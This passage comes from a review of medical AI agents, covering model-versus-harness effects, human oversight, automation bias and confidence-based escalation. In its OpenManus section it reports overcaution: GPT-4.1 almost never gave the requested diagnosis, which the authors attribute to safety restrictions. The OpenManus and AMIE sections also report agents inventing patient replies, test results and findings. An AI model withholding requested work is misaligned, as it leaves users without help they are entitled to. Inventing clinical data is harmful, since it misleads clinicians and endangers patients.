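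The study compared a whole system with a group of doctors, so it can't show how much the split into two agents contributed. The researchers' simulations suggest that newer models need less of this added structure. The need for a quick reply is still a good reason for the split, even if it doesn't improve the plan.

### Moving decisions into fixed code

Some steps don't need a language model, or at least not one that writes text. Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, point out that most of a tool call isn't open-ended, because the tool is on a list and the values are usually in the user's request or follow from it by a fixed rule, such as a unit conversion. Their agents therefore answer multiple-choice questions. "System 1" is Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking.

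Suppose a doctor writes "ceftriaxone 1 g IV" and the ordering tool requires a drug, dose, route and frequency. A decision model, which gives a probability for every option on a list, first picks the tool or "none of these". Ordinary code then finds every value in the request that could fill each field, and the same model picks one of them or an option such as "not specified". The model would probably pick 1 g for the dose. The doctor gave no frequency, so the code leaves that field blank and asks the doctor for it.

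Tzanis and Klontzas tested six such agents on requests for 157 imaging and biomedical research tools and compared them with nine language models that wrote their own tool calls.

| Measure | System 1 agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool, or rightly declined (best agent) | 97.0% | 95.2% |
| Whole request handled correctly (best agent) | 93.9% | 91.3% |
| Calls with an invented value | 0% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
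| Missing required value left for the user | 86.2% to 93.7% | At most 5.7% |

The count of zero invented values follows from the design, since the agent can only choose among values it has been shown, but it can still choose the wrong one. Each System 1 agent filled between two and six of the 174 missing values with some other value from the request, an error that a check for invented values would not catch. In a hospital, this could mean entering the patient's weight as the dose.

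The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. They received only the request, with no instruction to ask about missing values, and many of the values they invented were for optional settings that the user might not have minded. All nine were open models small enough to run on one graphics card, because the researchers wanted to keep patient data inside the hospital. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.1-Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would invent values as often.

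The method also needs a request that already contains the decision. The sentence "34-year-old woman, sudden pain on the lower right" doesn't mention the pelvic ultrasound she needs. A language model or a doctor has to think of it before fixed code can turn that choice into an order. Even then, if a doctor asked for "the usual dose", the system would have to ask which dose was meant, unless the hospital had written down its usual dose.

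## How much of the performance belongs to the model

A hospital with money for one improvement could pay for a newer model or for better software around its current model (the harness). The comparisons of MIRA and AMIE with doctors don't show which would help more, because each tested a single finished system. To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, researchers have to run several models in the same harness and the same model in several harnesses.

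### Swapping the model and the harness

Researchers need at least four combinations to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. They run an older and a newer model, each in a plain and a full harness, on the same patients. The numbers below are invented and show the share of patients for whom the agent completes an acceptable workup.

| Invented numbers | Plain harness | Full harness | Gain from the full harness |
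|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Newer model | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Gain from the newer model | 30 points | 15 points | |

The full harness adds 20 points to the older model and 5 to the newer one, so the interaction effect is 5 − 20 = −15 points.

With an interaction this large, the model's share of the performance depends on which upgrade comes first. The best combination of model and harness scores 35 points higher than the worst. A hospital that buys the newer model before the full harness will credit the model with 30 of those points, while one that buys the harness first will credit the model with 15. Both figures are correct. One sensible convention is to average the two orders, which gives the model 22.5 points and the harness 12.5.

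Experiments with more models and harnesses often report shares of variance instead. The analysis splits the score of model m in harness h into four terms:

$$y_{mh} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh}$$

Here μ is the average of all the scores, α is the amount by which the model's average differs from μ, β is the same for the harness, and γ is the interaction, which is the remainder. In the example, μ is 61.25, and α, β and γ are 11.25, 6.25 and 3.75 points in size. Squaring these three and dividing by their total gives 70% for the model, 22% for the harness and 8% for the interaction. Because squaring exaggerates the larger effect, the model's share is more than three times the harness's, even though its effect is less than twice as large.

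A swap should also change only one thing. *AI Consilium* (2026) points out that studies replacing one medical agent with several usually change other things too, so a better score doesn't prove that the discussion among the agents helped.

Real interactions can be larger than the one in the invented example. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on general computer work. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 57.1% in a harness called OpenHands but only 30.2% in a leaner one called PI. GPT-6 Astra completed 49.2% in OpenHands and 60.3% in PI. Claude therefore scored 27 percentage points lower in PI and GPT scored 11 points higher, an interaction of 38 points. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole interaction.

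Part of the reason seems to be that PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting without an error message. 34 runs hung this way. GPT usually set its own time limits. Models also didn't reliably score highest in their own developer's harness, and GPT never got its highest score in OpenAI's Codex.

### Five models in five harnesses

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran a larger version of the experiment on medical work. It put five models into five harnesses and ran every combination three times on 107 tasks. The agents calculated risk scores from patients' records, searched long histories for single facts, worked through clinical datasets, and handled insurance denials and similar paperwork in web portals. All five were open models of moderate size, well below the strongest models of late 2026.

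Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%. Because variance is measured in squared units, these shares mean that changing the model typically had roughly twice the effect of changing the harness. The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are compared. Adding a sixth, very weak model would have raised the model's share without making the choice of harness matter any less.

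These results count against the claim by Zhang and colleagues that, on long tasks, the harness often matters at least as much as the model. Across all five models, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did in every kind of task. The harness had the larger effect only in the search through long histories, and only when the comparison was limited to Wang and colleagues' three main models. However, Zhang and colleagues limited their claim to models of roughly equal ability, and these five may not be close enough in ability for it to apply.

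The harness mostly affected whether the model gave an answer. For calculation and history questions, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only two to six points. Helping an agent finish in time is a real contribution, because an unfinished run is no use to a patient, but it has little to do with medical judgement.

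The most striking interaction between model and harness was on the web portal tasks. Qwen3.6-35B completed 47% of them in Anthropic's Claude Code and 42% in Codex, a drop of 5 points. GPT-OSS-120B dropped 26 points, from 26% in Claude Code to zero in Codex, even though OpenAI makes both GPT-OSS-120B and Codex. The interaction is the difference between the two drops, 21 points.

Wang and colleagues also built their own small harness to test the effect of switching off one feature at a time. Removing the written plan that the harness showed the model at every step lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on the portal tasks by 18 points but did not lower Qwen3.6-35B's. Some features hurt performance. Hermes, one of the commercial-style harnesses, makes the model use a search function to find its tools, and turning that off raised Qwen's score on 12 portal tasks from 17% to 50%.

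Other weaknesses persisted in every harness tested. When Qwen had to find suitable clinical trials for a patient, it returned an average of 14 to 34, depending on the harness, although about five were right.

### AMIE's harness on an older and a newer model

Google's AMIE is the clearest medical example of a harness that loses value as the model improves. Liévin and colleagues reran their study as a simulation, with no human patients or raters. They compared three models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, the version of it they had trained for AMIE, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested each model in four setups: with a basic prompt alone, and with that prompt plus the sequence of model calls AMIE uses to write each reply, the separate planning agent, or both.

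Every combination went through the same 100 scenarios of three visits each. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients and also marked each of the 300 visits as favourable or not on 25 criteria. The table shows the results for five criteria and the unweighted average of all 25.

| Visits with a favourable rating | 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | 1.5 Flash, full harness | 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | 2.5 Flash, full harness |
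|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Checks that the patient understands | 62.7% | 77.3% | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0% | 82.3% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Gives the probable diagnosis | 87.7% | 91.3% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7% | 79.0% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Average of 25 criteria | 82.8% | 89.3% | 96.6% | 97.7% |

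On average, the harness added about six points to the old model's score and one to the new model's, an interaction of about −5 points. Replacing the old model with the new one added 14 points without the harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a basic prompt scored higher than the old model with the full harness.

Even on the old model, the harness hardly improved management plans, though it made the model much more thorough in conversation. The sequence of calls alone raised the average to 89.2%, and the planning agent alone raised it to 85.4%. Using both gave 89.3%, so the planning agent added almost nothing to the sequence.

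AMIE's special training didn't raise the average score either. The trained model scored 82.5% with the basic prompt and 87.4% with the full harness, both slightly below the scores of the original model without that training. It took better histories but wrote worse plans. For the trained model, the one Liévin and colleagues tested against physicians, the full harness was the outright best on only four of the 25 criteria and tied for best on four more, although they say it did best on the vast majority of criteria across the models.

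The simulation tests the harness incompletely because it left out every criterion about guidelines, and following guidelines is the planning agent's main job. In a separate test on 20 scenarios, retrieving guidelines, imposing a fixed structure and drafting several plans each improved the result. But that test compared designs of the planning agent rather than generations of models, so it can't show whether the newer model would still need these features.

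Second, the newer model had very little room to improve. With the full harness, the share of unfavourable ratings fell from 17.2% to 10.7% for the old model and from 3.4% to 2.3% for the new one. These are similar proportional cuts, of 38% and 31%. A harness that prevents nearly a third of the remaining failures could still be worth having in a clinic. However, the newer model's reduction amounts to about 80 ratings out of 7,500, and the newer model was also the judge. Language models tend to favour their own writing, so it may have overlooked faults in its own consultations and exaggerated the gain from changing the model.

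### OpenManus and the model inside it

While AMIE's developers built their harness for medicine, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose one, OpenManus, in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*. OpenManus is an open-source counterpart of the commercial agent Manus, with tools for browsing the web, running code and editing files. The researchers ran Meta's Llama-4 with and without OpenManus in AgentClinic's simulated consultations. They also tried a version with instructions and examples suited to a physician's assistant, and another that pushed the model to use its tools when unsure.

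| Llama-4 on 214 exam-derived consultations | Correct diagnosis | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 51.4% | 14,576 | 32 |
| Plain OpenManus | 48.1% | 92,954 | 39 |
| With the medical prompt | 56.5% | 142,316 | 55 |
| With the medical prompt and more tool use | 60.3% | 168,957 | 69 |

The best version beat the model alone by 8.9 points and used nearly 12 times as many tokens. The difference was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence of no effect, because a test with 214 cases can easily miss a true gain of that size. The plain harness scored slightly below the model alone, so the prompts apparently mattered more than the harness itself. Even the model "alone" relied on AgentClinic for the loop that passed questions and test results back and forth.

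On the 200 cases from hospital records, the plain harness scored 24.0% and the version with the medical prompt 28.0%. The paper's text gives 24.0% for Llama-4 alone, but its table gives 21.0%. The table is probably right, because its margin of error fits 21.0% and the paper later reports a gain of seven points. None of the differences in score was significant.

OpenManus did better on MedAgentsBench, a set of 862 difficult multiple-choice questions, where it raised Llama-4's score from 23.2% to 30.3%. This gain was statistically significant, partly because of the larger number of questions. OpenManus also used about 100 times as many tokens. Web search is more useful for a factual question than for a consultation in which the missing facts must come from the patient, and it may sometimes find the published question with its answer. Manus itself scored only 16.1%, but it is a closed system,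 so the researchers couldn't hold its model fixed to find out why.

GPT-4.1 diagnosed just 1.4% of the exam-derived consultations correctly. Lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain this, since it scored 28.8% on MedAgentsBench, above Llama-4 alone. Its score was so low because it almost never gave a diagnosis within the 20 turns allowed. On the consultations with images, it ended 93% of cases without one. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's built-in safety restrictions. A harness that required a diagnosis on the last turn might have recovered much of the loss, but they ran OpenManus only with Llama-4. The 50-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama-4 is therefore a poor measure of the difference in their medical ability.

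Adapting the harness also reduced the number of diagnoses influenced by invented information, a benefit the score did not reflect. Plain OpenManus often invented a patient's reply or a test result, and this influenced the diagnosis in 149 of the 214 cases. With the medical prompt and more tool use, the number fell to 77. The affected cases were diagnosed about as accurately as the others, perhaps because an invention sometimes led the model to ask for more information, but a doctor reading the trace would still object to invented test results.

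### Whether better models make the harness redundant

The Decoder's news report *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* uses AMIE to argue that, in general, a harness compensates for a weak model and becomes redundant when a stronger one arrives, sometimes because the harness has fed into the new model's training data. The report goes too far in saying that a stronger model can cite guidelines without a harness, because the AMIE simulation didn't score that. But other experiments support the general argument.

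Training can move skill from outside the model to inside it. In the UK Biobank study by Shao and colleagues, the small model used the same tools throughout and answered 46.0% of questions correctly before training, 65.7% after imitating a larger model's recorded investigations, and 76.1% after practising on its own with further feedback. A harness with a fixed list of investigation steps might have given the untrained model some of that improvement, but the trained model would no longer need that harness.

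Models can also absorb reference works. On the American half of RxQA, the medication test, access to the drug label raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 48.1% to 69.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 73.1% to 74.7%. The researchers' choice of questions exaggerates the older model's gain, but a model that has already learned a common drug's label gains little from access to it. This doesn't extend to information newer than the model, as Bergamaschi and colleagues showed in their tests on recently changed guidelines.

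Some harness features become unnecessary because models can take in more text. When Wang and colleagues capped the model's input at about 65,000 tokens on the portal tasks, removing automatic summaries of earlier steps lowered Qwen's score by 39 points. At the models' normal input limits, the harnesses wrote summaries in only 2% to 5% of runs.

The usual reply is that much of a medical harness serves purposes other than helping the model think. The Decoder itself makes this point about MIRA, whose tools serve partly to connect a model to a hospital's systems. A model can't learn this morning's potassium result from training, and an order has no effect until the hospital's software accepts it. Permissions are an even clearer case, because they must restrict the model however capable it is.

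This reply is correct but limited. Every agent needs access to the record, so access explains differences in performance only where one agent has more of it than another. The connecting software can also become simpler. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave current agents a command line, raw patient data and minimal instructions, and left them to work out how to open a scan or search a database. A hospital might eventually replace a dozen specialised tools with a general one, but it would still have to decide which records the agent may open and which orders need a doctor's approval.

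The main dispute is about aids such as checklists, treatment guides and the division of work among agents. These help the model think, so a better model could in principle make them redundant, but on long tasks that hadn't happened by early 2026. *Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, in a simulated six-hour emergency department shift with 12 patients competing for four beds. The baseline already had clinical tools and a handwritten manual. The researchers added a library of treatment guidance, three subagents with narrow jobs, and a second agent that rewrote the manual after studying earlier shifts.

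| Average score out of 5, over ten shifts | Baseline | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 4.39 | 4.38 |
| Critical actions | 2.94 | 3.67 |
| Timeliness | 3.34 | 3.79 |

The additions left diagnosis unchanged and raised the score for critical actions by 25%. In one case, both versions identified a patient's atrial flutter, a fast and abnormal heart rhythm. The baseline never ordered a drug to slow the heart, and the patient got worse. In the fuller version, the treatment subagent detected the omission. The baseline's care also worsened as the shift went on. The share of patients it discharged or admitted with at most one treatment ordered rose from 16% in the first two hours to 57% in the last two. With the additions, that share rose only from 10% to 12%.

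Six of the ten shifts were used to develop the new manual. On the other four, the gain in critical actions was still 22% and significant, but the gain in timeliness was not significant. Language models did all the grading, and each version went through each shift only once. Yuan and colleagues used only one model, so nobody knows whether the same additions would help a stronger model less.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from the harness around them. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) found that a multi-agent system for patients who had left hospital raised the weaker of two models by 24.8% and the stronger by 17.5%. Gains measured as a percentage of the starting score look larger for the model that starts lower, so the difference in points may be smaller. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a better test because it stated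 its prediction in advance, though it used general research tasks. It predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model instead gained the most from the structured harnesses, and the choice of harness changed its accuracy by as much as 28 points.

Differences in task difficulty could explain why these results differ from AMIE's. The newer model already gets 97% of the ratings right in a text consultation, so a harness has almost no errors left to fix there, but even a strong model leaves much of the work unfinished over a six-hour shift or a research task with dozens of steps. If so, the harness would become redundant for one kind of work at a time, and developers would keep finding uses for it on longer tasks.

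The newest medical results can't test this explanation. On the 75 tasks in *HealthAgentBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 57.3% and GPT-6 Astra on 50.7%, a difference of five tasks. Claude ran only in Claude Code and GPT only in Codex, so Claude's lead could come from the model, the harness or how well the two work together.

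## What human users and supervisors add or take away

Most experiments that swap models and harnesses run without people. In a clinic, people supply much of an agent's information and decide what happens to its output, so the same software can work well for one group of users and badly for another. People have four roles in working with a medical agent, and one doctor may fill several in a day.

| Job | For the woman with abdominal pain | How it can fail |
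|---|---|---|
| Supplying information | She says that the pain started suddenly | She leaves it out because nobody asked |
| Approving each action | A doctor releases the order for the antibiotic | The doctor approves it without checking the allergies |
| Handling escalated cases | A surgeon takes over when the agent can't choose between appendicitis and a twisted ovary | The agent is sure of the wrong diagnosis and never calls the surgeon |
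| Auditing afterwards | A quality team reads a sample of last month's traces | The team finds the error after she has gone home |

The jobs left to people depend on how much the agent may do alone. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* sorts medical systems into four levels. At level 0, a system explains general matters, such as what an MRI scan is. At level 1, it extracts or reorganises information, such as listing the drugs in a discharge note. At level 2, it recommends something for a particular patient, and at level 3, it prepares actions and queues them for a person to approve. The scale has no level for an agent that handles most patients alone and escalates the rest. Other scales define each level by the user's role, from operator to observer.

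In practice, few people in the field claim to have gone past level 3. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States in the second half of 2025, and nearly all of them agreed on this point. One described current systems as "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that would make a clinical judgement by itself. Interviewees pointed out that the systems are sometimes wrong, that doctors are responsible for the results, and that clinical work involves many people. Ordering a wheelchair, for example, requires nurses, doctors, administrators and a lot of forms. Few of the interviewees mainly treated patients, so the interviews are better evidence of how people in the field describe these systems than of what hospitals use.

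When a person must approve every action, the patient's care depends on how well the person and the agent perform together, which can be better or worse than how either would perform alone.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in written scenarios, such as having a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

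| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at any point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

About 26 points were lost during the conversations, partly because participants did not always give the models the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

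The participants then lost another 34 points or more by choosing badly from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were relevant. Of the conditions in the participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking at random from those suggestions.

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users. No group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the level of care. Working alone, GPT-4o had chosen the right level in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%. Nearly all of that 16-point difference disappeared when people used the models, so a health service would have gained almost nothing by picking the chatbot that scored best alone.

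All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also healthy people working from written scenarios, without the fear or physical sensations of a real illness. But the result still casts doubt on tests with simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, and its scores on the scenarios didn't predict which ones people would find hard. AgentClinic and MIRA's emergency department also used language models as patients.

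### Cardiologists with and without AMIE

Doctors don't necessarily gain from a model's help, even though they know which facts matter. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on six written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians.

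A later trial with Google's AMIE had a more encouraging result. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, used the test results of 107 real patients referred to a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each patient, one with AMIE and one without. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its assessment and ask it questions in a chat. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and received only written reports, while all the cardiologists could also open the scans. A specialist then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which one had used AMIE.

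| Specialists' verdict on 107 cases | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The figures for errors and omissions are better evidence than the preferences. O'Sullivan and colleagues report P = 0.02 for the overall preference, but their test treats the two percentages as if they came from separate sets of cases. Excluding ties, specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 50 cases and the unassisted one in 35, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time if they had no real preference. The tests for errors (P = 0.033) and omissions (P = 0.0021) accounted for the pairing of the cases.

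AMIE clearly helped the cardiologists, but the trial didn't compare their assessments with AMIE's, so it can't show how much the cardiologists improved on them. The cardiologists' comments suggest that they sometimes did. In one case, AMIE didn't have access to the test dates and concluded that two measurements of the heart's pumping strength contradicted each other, so one must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between the two tests.

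The cardiologists reported that AMIE had invented probably significant information in 6.5% of cases, such as an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report. AMIE usually corrected itself when they challenged it. But the 6.5% includes only the inventions they noticed, and 13.1% of the assisted assessments still contained a significant error. The cardiologists worked from old records without meeting the patients, so the trial is weak evidence of how AMIE would affect a real consultation.

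### Coaching and red alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool that advises clinicians during patient visits. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o and works inside the record software. Each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, the model reviews the visit so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge but may then ignore.

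Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Clinicians used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the first month, clinicians received the tool and some initial training, and after that Penda began active coaching. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, and managers showed clinicians how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their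 notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the drugs.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. (For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.) Although the model did not change, the share later fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

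The improvement can't be credited to coaching alone, because engineers also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who wrote down more because of an alert could look like a better doctor. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Patients of the two groups were about equally likely to say eight days later that they weren't feeling better.

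In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether AI Consult improved patients' health. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result slightly favoured AI Consult, but the difference was not significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Clinical notes in the AI group had about 1.7 times higher odds of showing an appropriate diagnosis, and likewise for an appropriate treatment plan.

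An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision justified in 28.4% of cases.

This may help explain why better notes didn't lead to clearly better health. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same chain, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult. And most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so any tool has few failures to prevent.

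### When the advice is wrong

Following more advice helps only if the advice is right. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from bad advice. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. They were not told that one group would receive error-free suggestions and the other would receive suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

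The course evidently didn't fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so the difference could come partly from good advice helping one group and partly from bad advice harming the other. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a no-advice baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly worse than with no advice.

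Experience gives some protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
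| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The experiment shows how strong automation bias can be, but it doesn't measure the usual effect, because the researchers deliberately built up the radiologists' trust. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose that trust quickly.

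Agents may make the problem worse, because people rely on a machine more when its answer is harder to check. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but an agent's treatment plan may come from hundreds of model calls that, as Kantor points out, the user often never sees. Showing the reasons doesn't reliably help, since explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong advice.

### Reviewing later, or only when the agent is unsure

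In asynchronous oversight, a doctor reviews an agent's work after its conversation with the patient has ended. Google built a guardrailed version of AMIE that takes a patient's history by text chat but is barred from giving individual medical advice. It then drafts a note with a likely diagnosis and a plan, which a primary care physician edits and approves before the patient receives any advice.

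The arrangement lets one physician review several patients in a row and makes it harder for the agent to give dangerous advice on its own. But the physician sees only the answers to the questions the agent asked. If the agent never asked the woman with abdominal pain how quickly the pain began, the note may read like ordinary appendicitis. The physician would have to notice the gap and contact her again, and a twisted ovary needs treatment before the evening's review.

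Asynchronous oversight still requires a doctor to review every case, whereas escalation by confidence sends a doctor only the cases where the agent seems unsure. An agent's stated confidence is weak evidence, so Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, measured how consistent its diagnoses were instead. Their agent used an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, and ran entirely on a hospital's own computers. They ran it five times on each of 551 simulated emergency cases and calculated how similar the five diagnoses were. The agent kept cases with a consistency score of at least 0.90, and the rest went to a doctor.

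| | Cases | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 272 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Sent to a doctor | 279 | 49 | 17.6% |
| All cases | 551 | 52 | 9.4% |

Consistency separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer, with an AUROC of 86.0% compared with 74.7% (50% is chance). The advantage became clearer when the researchers withheld the history from the simulated patient, which made its answers unreliable. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and consistency fell with it. For pneumonia, the model's own probability rose as its accuracy dropped.

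The method uses about five times as many tokens as a single run. It also can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In a harder set of published cases, the agent repeatedly diagnosed a bone marrow cancer in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive gland. Even with the best cut-off for that set, the agent kept 32.0% of the cases and had an accuracy of only 89.9%. The same cut-off can also give different results in different configurations. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the program that compares the diagnoses, the share of cases the agent kept at a cut-off of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy.

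### How many errors a review removes

No doctor reviewed the 279 escalated cases, so the study shows where the errors went, not how many a doctor would have caught. Suppose the agent's error rate is e, a share r of its errors falls in cases that someone reviews, and the reviewer catches and corrects a share d of those. The error rate after the review is

$$e_{\text{left}} = e(1 - r \cdot d)$$

Zhang and colleagues' agent made errors in 52 of 551 cases (e = 9.4%), and 49 of those 52 were selected for review (r = 94%). If the doctor catches 80% of the errors in the reviewed cases, the error rate falls to 9.4% × (1 − 0.94 × 0.80), or about 2.3%. If the same number of cases were chosen at random, the doctor would see only about half of the errors, and the rate would be 5.6%.

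The table adds two lower values of d from the mammogram experiment. Reading a mammogram is a different task, so these values show only what would happen if automation bias were as strong here as in that experiment.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 279 cases chosen by consistency | 279 cases chosen at random | All 551 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| 45.5% (very experienced radiologists) | 5.4% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
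| 19.8% (inexperienced radiologists) | 7.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

Once a doctor reviews the uncertain half of the cases, reviewing the other half adds little. A more attentive reviewer would help far more. Reviewing every case could even leave more errors than reviewing only the uncertain half, if the doubled caseload tired the doctor enough to lower d from 80% to below about 75%.

The formula also assumes that the doctor never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The agent was right in 230 of the 279 escalated cases. If the doctor wrongly changed 5% of those, the 11 or 12 new errors would raise the final error rate from 2.3% to 4.4%. The doctor should probably see all five of the agent's diagnoses, since seeing only one could hide the disagreement that caused the escalation.

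The other limit is reviewers' time. If an agent handles N cases a day, a share s goes to review and each review takes t minutes, the reviewers need N × s × t minutes a day. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described an assistant for adjusting brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, including the review. If emergency cases took the same times, doctors would need 50 hours to handle 200 cases without the agent. With it, they would need 16.7 hours to review every case, or 8.3 hours, roughly one doctor's working day, to review only the uncertain half. At one minute per case, reviewing that half would take 1.7 hours, but a doctor who spends one minute on a difficult case will probably catch fewer errors.

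Auditing a sample takes less time, but as with the 20 patients in the cancer study, a small sample can't rule out rare harm. Before expanding an earlier version of AI Consult, Penda's quality team checked 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess, but the true rate could still have been as high as about 3%. In the later trial, the panel gave 11 of the 1,000 red alerts its worst rating, "unsafe and inappropriate". The tool had changed by then, and red alerts aren't typical of all its advice, but an audit of 99 cases would have about a one-in-three chance of missing unsafe advice that occurred at that rate.

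### Skills that fade without practice

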